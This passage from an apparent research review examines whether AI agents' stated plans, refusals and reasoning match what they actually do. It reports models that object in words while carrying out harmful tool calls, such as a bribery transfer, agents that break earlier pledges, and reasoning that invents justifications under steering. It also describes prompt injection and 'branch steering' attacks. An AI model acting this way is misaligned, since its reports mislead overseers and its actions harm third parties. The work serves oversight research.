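| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |

Gemma, the weakest of the three models on ALFWorld, gained even more there. It completed 15% of the tasks with the plan as context and 56% when software enforced the mode it had chosen.

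The last column overstates the benefit a developer could expect from enforcement, because Oota and colleagues picked the best mode after seeing the results on the same tasks. The column before it is a fairer test, since the model had to choose a mode in advance. When the researchers randomly reassigned each model's choices among the tasks 5,000 times, the real choices did no better than the shuffled ones on any benchmark. The declared modes therefore reflected each model's general preferences, and the researchers found no sign that the models matched modes to particular tasks.

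The search executor also has an advantage because it tries an average of 3.35 candidate plans per task, each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the most promising run. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent three times and let the same judge choose. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek's success rate from 44% to 53%, still far below the 92% it reached with search. Even counting a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded gave only 60%, so extra attempts don't explain most of the gain. On SWE-bench, however, three plain attempts did slightly better than search for both models tested.

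Search also depends on being able to start over. A text game or a copy of a code repository can be reset, but an agent that has sent an email or bought a ticket can't try other plans from the same starting point.

The hierarchical executor has no such control of its own. It calls the model many more times than the ReAct loop does and gives each small piece of the task to a separate worker. On SWE-bench, it beat the plan in context by 8 points for DeepSeek, but it beat three plain attempts with a judge by only 3 points.

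It is also unclear how closely the agents followed the enforced plans. Oota and colleagues didn't run the checker on them because the software's log already shows that it handed out the steps in order, but the log doesn't show what the agent did with each step. In ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the prompts for the predefined, hierarchical and search workers call their piece of the plan "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell them to ignore it if the task needs something else. The software therefore enforced the order of the suggestions, but the model could do something different at each step.

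The SWE-bench results suggest that the agent often departed from its plan or ran out of steps before finishing it. DeepSeek's hierarchical plans contained an average of 13.7 steps, of which the agent completed 2.0. It finished the plan on 0.5% of tasks in the one round for which the researchers report this figure. Hierarchical planning was still DeepSeek's most successful mode on that benchmark. One successful plan, which the researchers later used as an example in other prompts, included instructions to run tests at four points, although the environment did not allow the agent to run tests.

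The executors raised success, particularly on ALFWorld, but the evidence doesn't show that they did so by carrying out the plan. Smaller assignments, more calls to the model and repeated attempts could have helped even if the executors didn't follow the plan. Oota and colleagues did not run the same executors with a plan written for an unrelated task, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

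### Programs written before the agent reads anything

Other systems enforce a plan much more strictly, mainly for security. An agent that reads email or web pages may come across a prompt injection, which is text containing hidden instructions from an attacker. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) limits the damage by having a model write the whole plan as a program before the system reads anything an attacker could have written.

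Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the electricity bill that arrived by email. The plan might look like this:

```python
email  = find_email("electricity bill")
amount = extract(email, "amount due")
pay("Northern Electric", amount)
```

The planning model receives the user's request but not the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. At the second line, a separate model reads the email and returns a value, but can't issue commands. If the email contains an instruction to send $5,000 to another account, the interpreter doesn't carry it out, because no line of the program does that.

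The email can still contain a false amount, so CaMeL also labels each value with its origin and checks a policy before any sensitive call. For example, a policy could block a payment whose amount comes from an untrusted email.

The plan here is the program that runs, so a reviewer who reads it knows every call the agent could make and in what order, without having to judge whether the plan was sincere or influenced the model. This link between plan and action is far stronger than any in the ALFWorld tests.

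*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on the policy checks halves the share of tasks that CaMeL completes in the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday assistant tasks with injected attacks. The program is fixed in both cases, so the loss comes from the policies, and the comparison doesn't measure whether planning in advance also lowers task completion.

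*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that loss, because it leaves the policies out. It adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. The average plan grew from 52 lines of code on AgentDojo to 213, with about 40 branches, and roughly half of the plan went unused in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Some smaller open models improved, by up to 19%, perhaps because the planning instructions supplied a good routine that they lacked.

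A fixed program can also have results the user never intended. Foerster and colleagues describe an advertisement made to look like a cookie banner. The plan already contains a step that finds and closes such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website, even though every action was in the plan. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker can't add steps but can influence which of the existing ones run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents, and the same limitation remains. The text one agent reads may determine which of two prepared requests that agent sends to another, but the text can't create a third request.

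How much a reviewer learns from such a program depends on how specific its calls are. `pay("Northern Electric", amount)` leaves only the amount open, while a click at coordinates that another model will supply could do almost anything. The repair of `mean` would be closer to the click, because a planner that hasn't seen `stats.py` can't write the patch in advance. Its program would need a step like "ask another model for a patch and save it", which doesn't show the reviewer what the patch will contain.

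The interpreter has to be sound as well. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking can miss a secret when the program skips an instruction. If a high bank balance causes the program to skip the line that would have changed a variable, the variable keeps its "public" label even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. They built an alternative agent on a language with machine-checked security proofs. With enforcement always on, it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

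A fixed plan may not be necessary for this kind of protection. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works in an ordinary ReAct loop, while a type system limits what it may do with each piece of data. It completed a share of AgentDojo tasks comparable to CaMeL's and blocked every injection except one, in which the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. If the aim is only to stop harmful actions, limits on individual actions may be enough and leave the agent free to change its plan, but they don't give a reviewer a list of what the agent will do.

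### Refusals that come with the action

Agents also say what they won't do, and these statements are easier to compare with their behavior. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. Its 194,400 runs covered 108 scenarios in five languages, with varying social pressure and with or without a reminder to act ethically. The models had 21 ordinary tools for tasks such as filtering candidates, deleting files and sending messages.

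In 16,822 runs, the model called a tool that could change something and supplied a meaningful argument. A judge model read the final text and tool calls from each run. In 86.19% of these runs, the model did the harmful thing without objecting, and in 8.57% it did so while refusing or objecting in words. In most of the rest, it took defensive action, such as reporting the request to the compliance department.

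In one of the mixed cases, a user asked Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector and record the payment as consulting. The model issued a transfer of 50,000 reais with verification switched off, then changed the transfer's description. In its reply, it confirmed the payment, warned that bribery is prohibited and recommended legal alternatives.

The 1,441 mixed cases make up 8.57% of the runs with substantive tool calls, not of all runs or all refusals. More than 177,000 other runs had no substantive call. If most of those were refusals, the model also carried out the request in roughly one in a hundred of the cases where it refused in words. Someone who read only the text would then be right nearly every time, but would miss the cases that matter most, in which the model refused and acted anyway.

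The mixed cases are also concentrated in a few models, with three Llama models accounting for more than 60% of them. In half of the cases where Llama 4 Scout made a substantive call, it refused or objected while carrying out the harmful request. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so the benchmark found no mixed cases for them.

The exact rate is uncertain. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with the judge on 14 of the 21 it had marked as mixed. Adjusting for the judge's errors gives an estimate of 12.89%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 24%. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an objection. In the bribery case, for example, the warning came with a completed payment, which is hardly a refusal. Two other judge models found similar rates to the main judge on a shared sample, so the phenomenon is fairly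 well established.

Calls made with an objection were almost as likely to have an effect as calls made without one. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the stored calls in a simulated company, the calls changed something in 69% of the mixed cases and 74% of the cases without an objection.

The judge read these objections in the model's final text, which, unlike a plan, often came after the tool call, as in the bribery case. *Lumen-bench* therefore shows that an agent's words and actions can conflict within the same run, but it doesn't measure how well earlier words predict later actions.

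### Pledges made in advance

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) carried out 5,760 runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash across 12 regulated fields. In the first of each run's three turns, they asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then gave it a scenario with several options, some of which complied with the rules. In the third turn, they challenged its choice and recorded what it chose next.

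A judge model rated the strength of each initial pledge from 1 to 5, and every pledge scored at least 4. In the standard condition, where the prompt also described the agent as committed to the rules, the agents later broke the pledge in 2.9% of runs with Gemma, 5.5% with DeepSeek and 6.2% with GLM.

The pledge was therefore accurate at least 93% of the time, but because every agent made it, it can't be used to distinguish the runs that complied from those that didn't. Guessing "will comply" every time would have been just as accurate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a more specific question, such as asking the agent to recall the policy for the scenario, might produce more varied answers.

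The agents in this experiment chose from a list and used no tools, so a real task would give them more ways to depart from what they had said. Every run included the pledge, so the results can't show whether making it changed the later choice. Testing this requires experiments that alter or remove what the model has written.

In one comparison, Gemma's pledges barely reflected a change in its behavior. When the researchers removed the description of the agent's principles and its invented memories of resisting pressure, Gemma's compliance fell from 97.1% to 91.2%, but its pledges still scored 4 or 5 every time.

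## Experiments that edit or remove the written reasoning

To test whether a plan or other written reasoning causes the action that follows it, researchers overwrite the text while keeping the task, the model and the available actions the same. Any systematic change in the action must then come from the change in the text.

These experiments can answer two questions. One is whether the text can steer the action. Let $x$ be the situation, $r$ the reasoning that the model wrote, and $r'$ an edited version that argues for some other action $a'$:

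$$\text{steering} = \Pr(a' \mid x, r') - \Pr(a' \mid x, r)$$

The other is whether the model needs the text to reach the right action. With $\varnothing$ for no written reasoning:

$$\text{need} = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, r) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid x, \varnothing)$$

A high value for one doesn't imply a high value for the other. A commuter who knows the way home can still end up in the wrong town by following a satnav's wrong directions.

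### The first tests, on exam questions

Much of the method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected its reasoning. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The last two columns of the table give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake.

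| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the algebra questions, the model used its reasoning and benefited from it. On the easy science questions, it mostly gave the same answer whatever the reasoning contained. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

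Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning didn't come simply from extra computing time. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit probably didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes and found that, on seven of the eight sets, written reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the largest model. This is probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions without writing anything. All of these results concern answers, and the researchers had no independent record of how the model reached them.

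### A wrong rationale for a household action

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that applies the method to actions. The paper's training procedure shows a model two possible next actions in random order, one from an expert and one proposed by the untrained model, and rewards it for picking the expert's. The reward does not depend on the reasoning the model writes.

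To see how the reasoning affected the choice, the researchers tested Qwen3-8B before and after this training on 400 new pairs of actions from ALFWorld, the household text game. In the first condition, the model reasoned freely. In the second, the software closed the reasoning block before the model had written anything. In the third, they filled the block with a plausible but wrong rationale for the worse action, as though the model had written it, and the model wrote only the choice.

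| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct with the wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the wrong rationale favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model did not need its reasoning to make these choices. Without it, the model got five more of the 400 pairs right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But with the wrong rationale, nearly all of its correct choices became incorrect.

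However, the 81.75% overstates how much the wrong rationale changed the model's choices. The worse actions in the training pairs came from the original model, so they were often mistakes it was already inclined to make. The test pairs were presumably built the same way. With its own reasoning, the model failed to pick the expert's action in 55% of pairs, and it may have picked the worse action in nearly all of those. The wrong rationale therefore raised the share of pairs in which the model picked the worse action by at least 27 points, but not necessarily by much more. By the same calculation, the rise for the trained model was at least 15 points.

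The trained model was much harder to mislead, but misleading rationales still lowered its accuracy by 36 points. In 21% of pairs it chose neither the right action nor the one the rationale supported, so part of that drop may come from confusion rather than from following the rationale. Removing the reasoning lowered its accuracy by only 5.75 points, or 23 pairs.

The two tests also rank the models in opposite orders by reliance on their written reasoning. The wrong rationale hurt the original model more, which suggests that the original relied more on its text. But only the trained model did worse when the text was missing, so a single score for "reliance on reasoning" would hide the difference between the two results.

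Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found a similar disagreement between two measures of faithfulness on science questions. In cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 54.3%, so they considered Qwen3-8B more faithful. But when they blocked each model's access to its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less. They conclude that the removal measure is unreliable on its own. Acknowledging a hint and depending on the written reasoning may also be different properties, in which case there is no reason to expect the two measures to agree.

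The household test is narrow because the model only had to choose between two candidate actions, which is easier than coming up with one, and the rationale concerned only the next step. When the original Qwen3-8B had to complete whole ALFWorld tasks, an instruction to think step by step raised its success rate from 33% to 50%. Reasoning that doesn't help a model choose between two given actions may still help it come up with good actions or keep track of a long task.

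### Driving commands that follow the text

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found, this time in driving, that written reasoning strongly influenced a model's decisions even though the model had little need for it. The researchers used data from the carmaker Li Auto to train models to look at a road scene and issue a navigation command. Their main measure was the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed commands. A model that reasoned first scored 72.14%. Its score fell to 11.84% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene, and to 16.80% when they kept its description of the scene and scrambled only the directions in it.

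A model trained without any reasoning scored 73.49%, slightly more than the one that reasoned first. Another, trained to issue the command first and explain it afterward, scored 74.50%. These models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show what any one of them needs to score well. A better comparison comes from a single model trained on both orders, which scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it issued the command first.

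Training probably explains why the written reasoning can influence the model so much yet help it so little. If the reasoning in the training examples almost always ends by stating the correct direction, the model can do well by copying that direction into the command, even if it could have worked out the direction from the image. A model that copies then fails badly when somebody alters the text.

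The written reasoning had much less influence when the model had to draw a path instead of naming a direction, and the mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Models also differed in how much they needed the reasoning. The least trained of the driving models gained about five points from reasoning first, and a robot-arm model completed 67.1% of tasks with reasoning, up from 62.0% without it. The robot-arm model reached 69.2% when it had learned to act first and explain later, so at least some of the benefit came from having reasoning in the training data rather than from writing it before each action.

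Written reasoning can also affect how a model moves in a simple grid world. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that inserting reasoning from another decision made the model more likely to take that decision's action.

### Planted errors that the model repairs

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had an agent based on GPT-4o answer questions step by step, then replaced its first reasoning step with a contradictory one. The agent rewrote all the later steps and answered again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how similar the two answers were. If they were nearly the same despite a strong contradiction, Khanzadeh counted it as a violation of faithfulness.

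The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the replacement step denied that humans cause climate change, but the agent gave almost the same answer as before. These "agents" answered questions rather than acting in an environment.

The size of the test is unclear, because the setup describes 500 questions but the results refer to 30 audited traces, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The three category rates can't come from those 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces in one category and 92% requires at least 12 in another. The large gap between mathematics and the factual questions is plausible, since it resembles the gap between algebra and easy science in the 2023 tests, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

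Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view, and treats this as strong evidence of unfaithfulness. That conclusion doesn't follow if the agent wrote the correction down. Suppose the planted step is "humans do not cause climate change" and the next one is "that is wrong, because the evidence shows otherwise". The final answer then agrees with the reasoning as a whole, and a reader can see why the planted step had no effect. It would be more worrying if the agent had kept arguing from the false premise and then given its original answer anyway. Comparing only the final answers can't distinguish these cases.

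Models trained to reason at length often correct errors in writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted the reasoning of nine such models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or unrelated text, and let each model continue. In most conditions, the models nearly always recovered. After one false statement about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Expressions of doubt rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

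These models would look unfaithful in a test that compared only their answers, although they had read the planted text and rejected it for a good reason. The edits also affected how much they wrote. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia made the reasoning of one strong model, QwQ-32B, 167% longer.

von Recum and colleagues also provide evidence that edited text can be a poor substitute for a model's own. When they inserted a correct step written by a different model, one of the models still responded with "Wait" before deciding that the step was right. Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning without changing its content removed most of the expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, often wrote much less, and made more mistakes than after most of the other edits. So an edit can change the outcome through its style alone, or fail to change it because the model recognizes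 something foreign. Neither result shows how the model would have used a similar sentence that it had written itself.

### Larger models and their written steps

Factual questions are a poor way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning, because the model may remember the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented names, so the model has to look up each fact in the prompt. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, uses a puzzle in which every correct step is known in advance.

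Suppose four boxes hold the letters A to D, and a model has to track a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. After two swaps the correct arrangement is B C A D, but the researcher changes the model's text to D C A B and lets it continue. If the last instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that follows the edited text will answer D C B A. A model that repairs the error will answer B C D A, and any other answer is a new mistake.

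Xin tested 25 models on 1,800 of these puzzles, with between 2 and 24 swaps each. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit | Followed the edit | Solved two swaps without writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 85.2% | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 99.8% | 98.4% | 43.3% |

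Within each family, larger models followed the edit more often, mostly because they were better at tracking swaps. A model that can't track swaps can't update an edited arrangement correctly, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it relies on the text. Xin therefore repeated the comparison using only puzzles where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. On those, Qwen3-0.6B followed the edit 44% of the time, still far less often than the 14-billion-parameter version.

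The models also needed the written steps. Without them, even the largest model did no better on four or more swaps than guessing, which gives the right arrangement one time in 24.

Different tasks may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2023 finding that larger models depend less on their reasoning. Many of the exam questions were easy enough for a large model to answer directly, whereas none of the models Xin tested could work through four swaps without writing. That could change, since the larger models already solved about half of the two-swap puzzles without any steps. If a future model can track 24 swaps internally, its written steps may matter as little as they did on the easy science questions.

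The models repaired the planted arrangement at most 6% of the time. Redoing one swap would have been enough, because the previous, correct arrangement was still in the text, although Xin argues that a repair required recomputing every swap from the start. The strongest models therefore relied on their latest written step without doing even this easy check. Xin had switched off Qwen3's longer reasoning mode, and models that reason at length might have caught more of the errors.

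### From single steps to whole plans

The household, driving and grid-world experiments measured only the next action each time, and the others measured answers. None of these experiments edited an agent's declared multi-step plan and then let the agent work through the task. The SWE-agent experiments came closer in one respect, because they followed agents through whole repairs, but they changed the developers' instructions rather than a plan the agent had written.

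For the agent repairing `mean`, a researcher could stop the run after the agent has written its plan, replace "write a test that calls mean([]) and fails" with "look for other functions that divide by the length of a list", and let the agent continue. This would test whether changing the plan changes what the agent does. The replacement should be a step that the same model sometimes writes for similar bugs, so that the agent has no reason to treat it differently from a step it wrote itself. In other runs, the researcher could remove the whole plan to test whether the agent needs it.

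Deleting only the reproduction step would be a weaker experiment. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that editing or removing a single reasoning step rarely changed the result, apparently because the model could recover the missing information from the other steps. The agent could likewise infer from the bug report, or from the later instruction to "rerun the test", that it should write a test. If it did, the researcher would learn that the deleted line was redundant, but not whether the rest of the plan mattered.

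## Measurements inside the network before and during the writing

To find out whether a model had chosen an action before it wrote anything, researchers examine the numbers the network computes while it reads the prompt and writes its reply. Editing a plan can show whether the text affects the action, but not whether the model had already chosen one.

### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called activations. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from such a list.

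Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agent repairing `mean` has settled on writing a reproduction test before it starts its plan. The researcher runs the agent on many bug reports and saves the activations $h$ from one layer at the last token of each prompt. Each run gets the label 1 if the agent later wrote a test and 0 if it didn't. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the prediction

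$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels, and checks the result on runs left out of the fitting.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen run with a test than to a randomly chosen run without one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, however rare the tests are.

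A high probe score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the action, but later layers may not use that information. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to rank the four possible moves in a small maze by how close each would bring the agent to the goal. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. In less than 2% of positions, the model chose the best move while the probe failed to identify it.

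Steering tests whether a direction in the activations influences behaviour. The researcher averages the activations of the runs with a test ($\mu_+$) and of those without ($\mu_-$), then adds a multiple of the difference while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the agent toward writing a test, and a negative one pushes it away. If this push changes what the agent does, and an equally large push in an unrelated direction does not, the original direction has some causal influence on the agent's behavior.

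A failed push is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading information may not be the best one for changing behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that pushing along the probe's own direction had small and inconsistent effects on the chosen move, and they got better results with a direction learned from how activations change when the values of the moves change. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which studies how models prepare a rhyme, therefore calls a place in the network "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there unusually well, but causally active only if swapping in activations from a different rhyme redirects the line.

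### Tool calls that a probe can predict

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods to study a common decision for agents, whether to call a tool. They tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on user requests and tool lists from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The predictions from before and after the reasoning agreed more than 80% of the time.

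This table shows how many decisions changed in the steering test at the strongest setting. Each entry is based on 100 new examples.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 7% to 79%, slightly wider than the range reported here. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

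The reasoning often justified the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "baby Shark" when its only tool could set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it again noted that the tool only changes the volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

Two judge models compared the reasoning with and without steering. Among the induced tool calls that both judges put in the same category, 156 of 161 involved invented facts or a constraint that the model acknowledged and then dismissed, compared with 4 of 88 suppressed calls. Suppression mostly made the model hesitate. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, for example, the steered model questioned whether the city needed a state and then asked the user for more details.

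The task probably explains much of this difference. The induced calls came from cases where the model would otherwise not have used a tool, often because none fitted the request or some detail was missing, so it had to invent or ignore something to justify the call. The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice caused by something else, but it does not show how often this happens without steering.

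The steering experiment also doesn't show that the activations before the reasoning caused the decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the direction from those activations but added it throughout the prompt and the reply, including where the model issued the call. The reasoning may have strengthened the effect, since the same intervention induced tool calls in 29% of Qwen3-4B's When2Call examples with reasoning off and 62% with it on.

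Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, saw similar inventions when they steered small models on yes-or-no questions. One model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Steering changed few answers when they tried it on a reasoning model.

### Forced choices in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tracked a decision throughout a model's reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a nine-by-nine text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the full grid, reasoned for a median of 1,480 tokens and then moved left, right, up or down.

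For 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points, usually 20 tokens apart, and forced an immediate answer. The probabilities of the four moves gave the model's preference at that point. Let $\hat{a}_k$ be the preferred move at point $k$. The preference has settled at the earliest point after which it never changes again:

$$k^{\text{com}} = \min\{\,k : \hat{a}_{k'} = \hat{a}_k \ \text{ for all } k' \ge k\,\}$$

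The model settled on its move at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model changed its preference six times on average before settling, so its choice was not fixed when the reasoning began. In most cases, it had mentioned at least one possible move in the text before settling.

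In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence in which the model committed to its move. In all but one of these, the forced choices had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

Both definitions may overstate the lead. A preference counts as settled from the moment it last changed, even if it was a weak guess that later reasoning confirmed. Before any reasoning, the model leaned toward "right", and decisions that ended in "right" settled earliest. A written commitment counts only if no later sentence mentions a different move. If the model writes that it will go right and then adds that left is blocked, the definition puts its commitment later than a reader would.

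The study's title refers to a gap between what the model appears to know and what it does. The researchers used probes to estimate the model's belief $\hat{q}$ about the current state, and inferred from its choices a value $g$ for each state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the gap for the chosen action $a_t$ is

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat{q}}\big[g(T(s,a_t))\big]$$

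The gap is zero when the model takes the action that its estimated beliefs and values favour. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterward, but the probe's exact accuracy in locating the agent also fell, from 35% to 13%. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the actions closer to the model's values without giving the model a more accurate representation of its location.

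The value estimates are rough, though. They predicted only 29% of unseen actions before reasoning and 45% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Value estimates that fit the choices better tend to show a smaller gap, so part of the improvement may come from the measurement.

Okcu and colleagues then tested what could change the model's move. When they transplanted reasoning from another decision, the move that went with that reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the model's original move. They also added a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Even a strong preference could therefore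 be changed, although the model's own reasoning often left it unchanged.

Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a classifier could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing the activations of all 12 tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer.

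The comparison is uneven because changing the text affects every layer and, in the transplant experiment, hundreds of tokens, whereas these edits left the rest of the reasoning available to the model. The classifier also measured how settled the model's choice was, not which move it favoured, so it gave little guidance about how to direct the edits. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model didn't use the information.

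### A decision that becomes readable late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report nearly the opposite of the tool-call result. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. This means that, given one case where the model spoke and one where it stayed silent, the probe ranked them correctly about two times in three. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored 0.631. The difference is within the variation between repeated tests, so the activations provided little information beyond the text. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

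The late score is less impressive than it looks, because by then the reasoning has usually stated a conclusion and the next token is the decision. A probe that succeeds at that point may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained two probes on the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. The other had to identify the final answer and was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

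Mendi and Bent's more informative result is therefore the low score early on. They also probed at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, and the score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68. This suggests that the decision formed late, but the probe may have missed something. When they cut off the reasoning halfway, 28% of decisions changed, compared with 40% when they replaced all of it with neutral filler. The first half evidently influenced the decision, although the probe at the halfway point did no better than the text classifier.

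The flat line in the conversation study, and perhaps the dip in the tool-call study, may partly reflect the use of single-token probes. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), probes that read a single token performed near chance on long reasoning, while probes that combined information from many tokens could predict the final answer.

### Task, training and cues in the prompt

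The kind of task explains much of the disagreement. Cox and colleagues probed five small models just before the models reasoned about four types of question. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of question | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
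| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The early probe did worst where reasoning helped most. This makes sense, because an answer the model works out during reasoning can't be fully present beforehand. One exception is Qwen 2.5 7B, which gained 12 points from reasoning about anachronisms even though the early probe predicted its answers perfectly.

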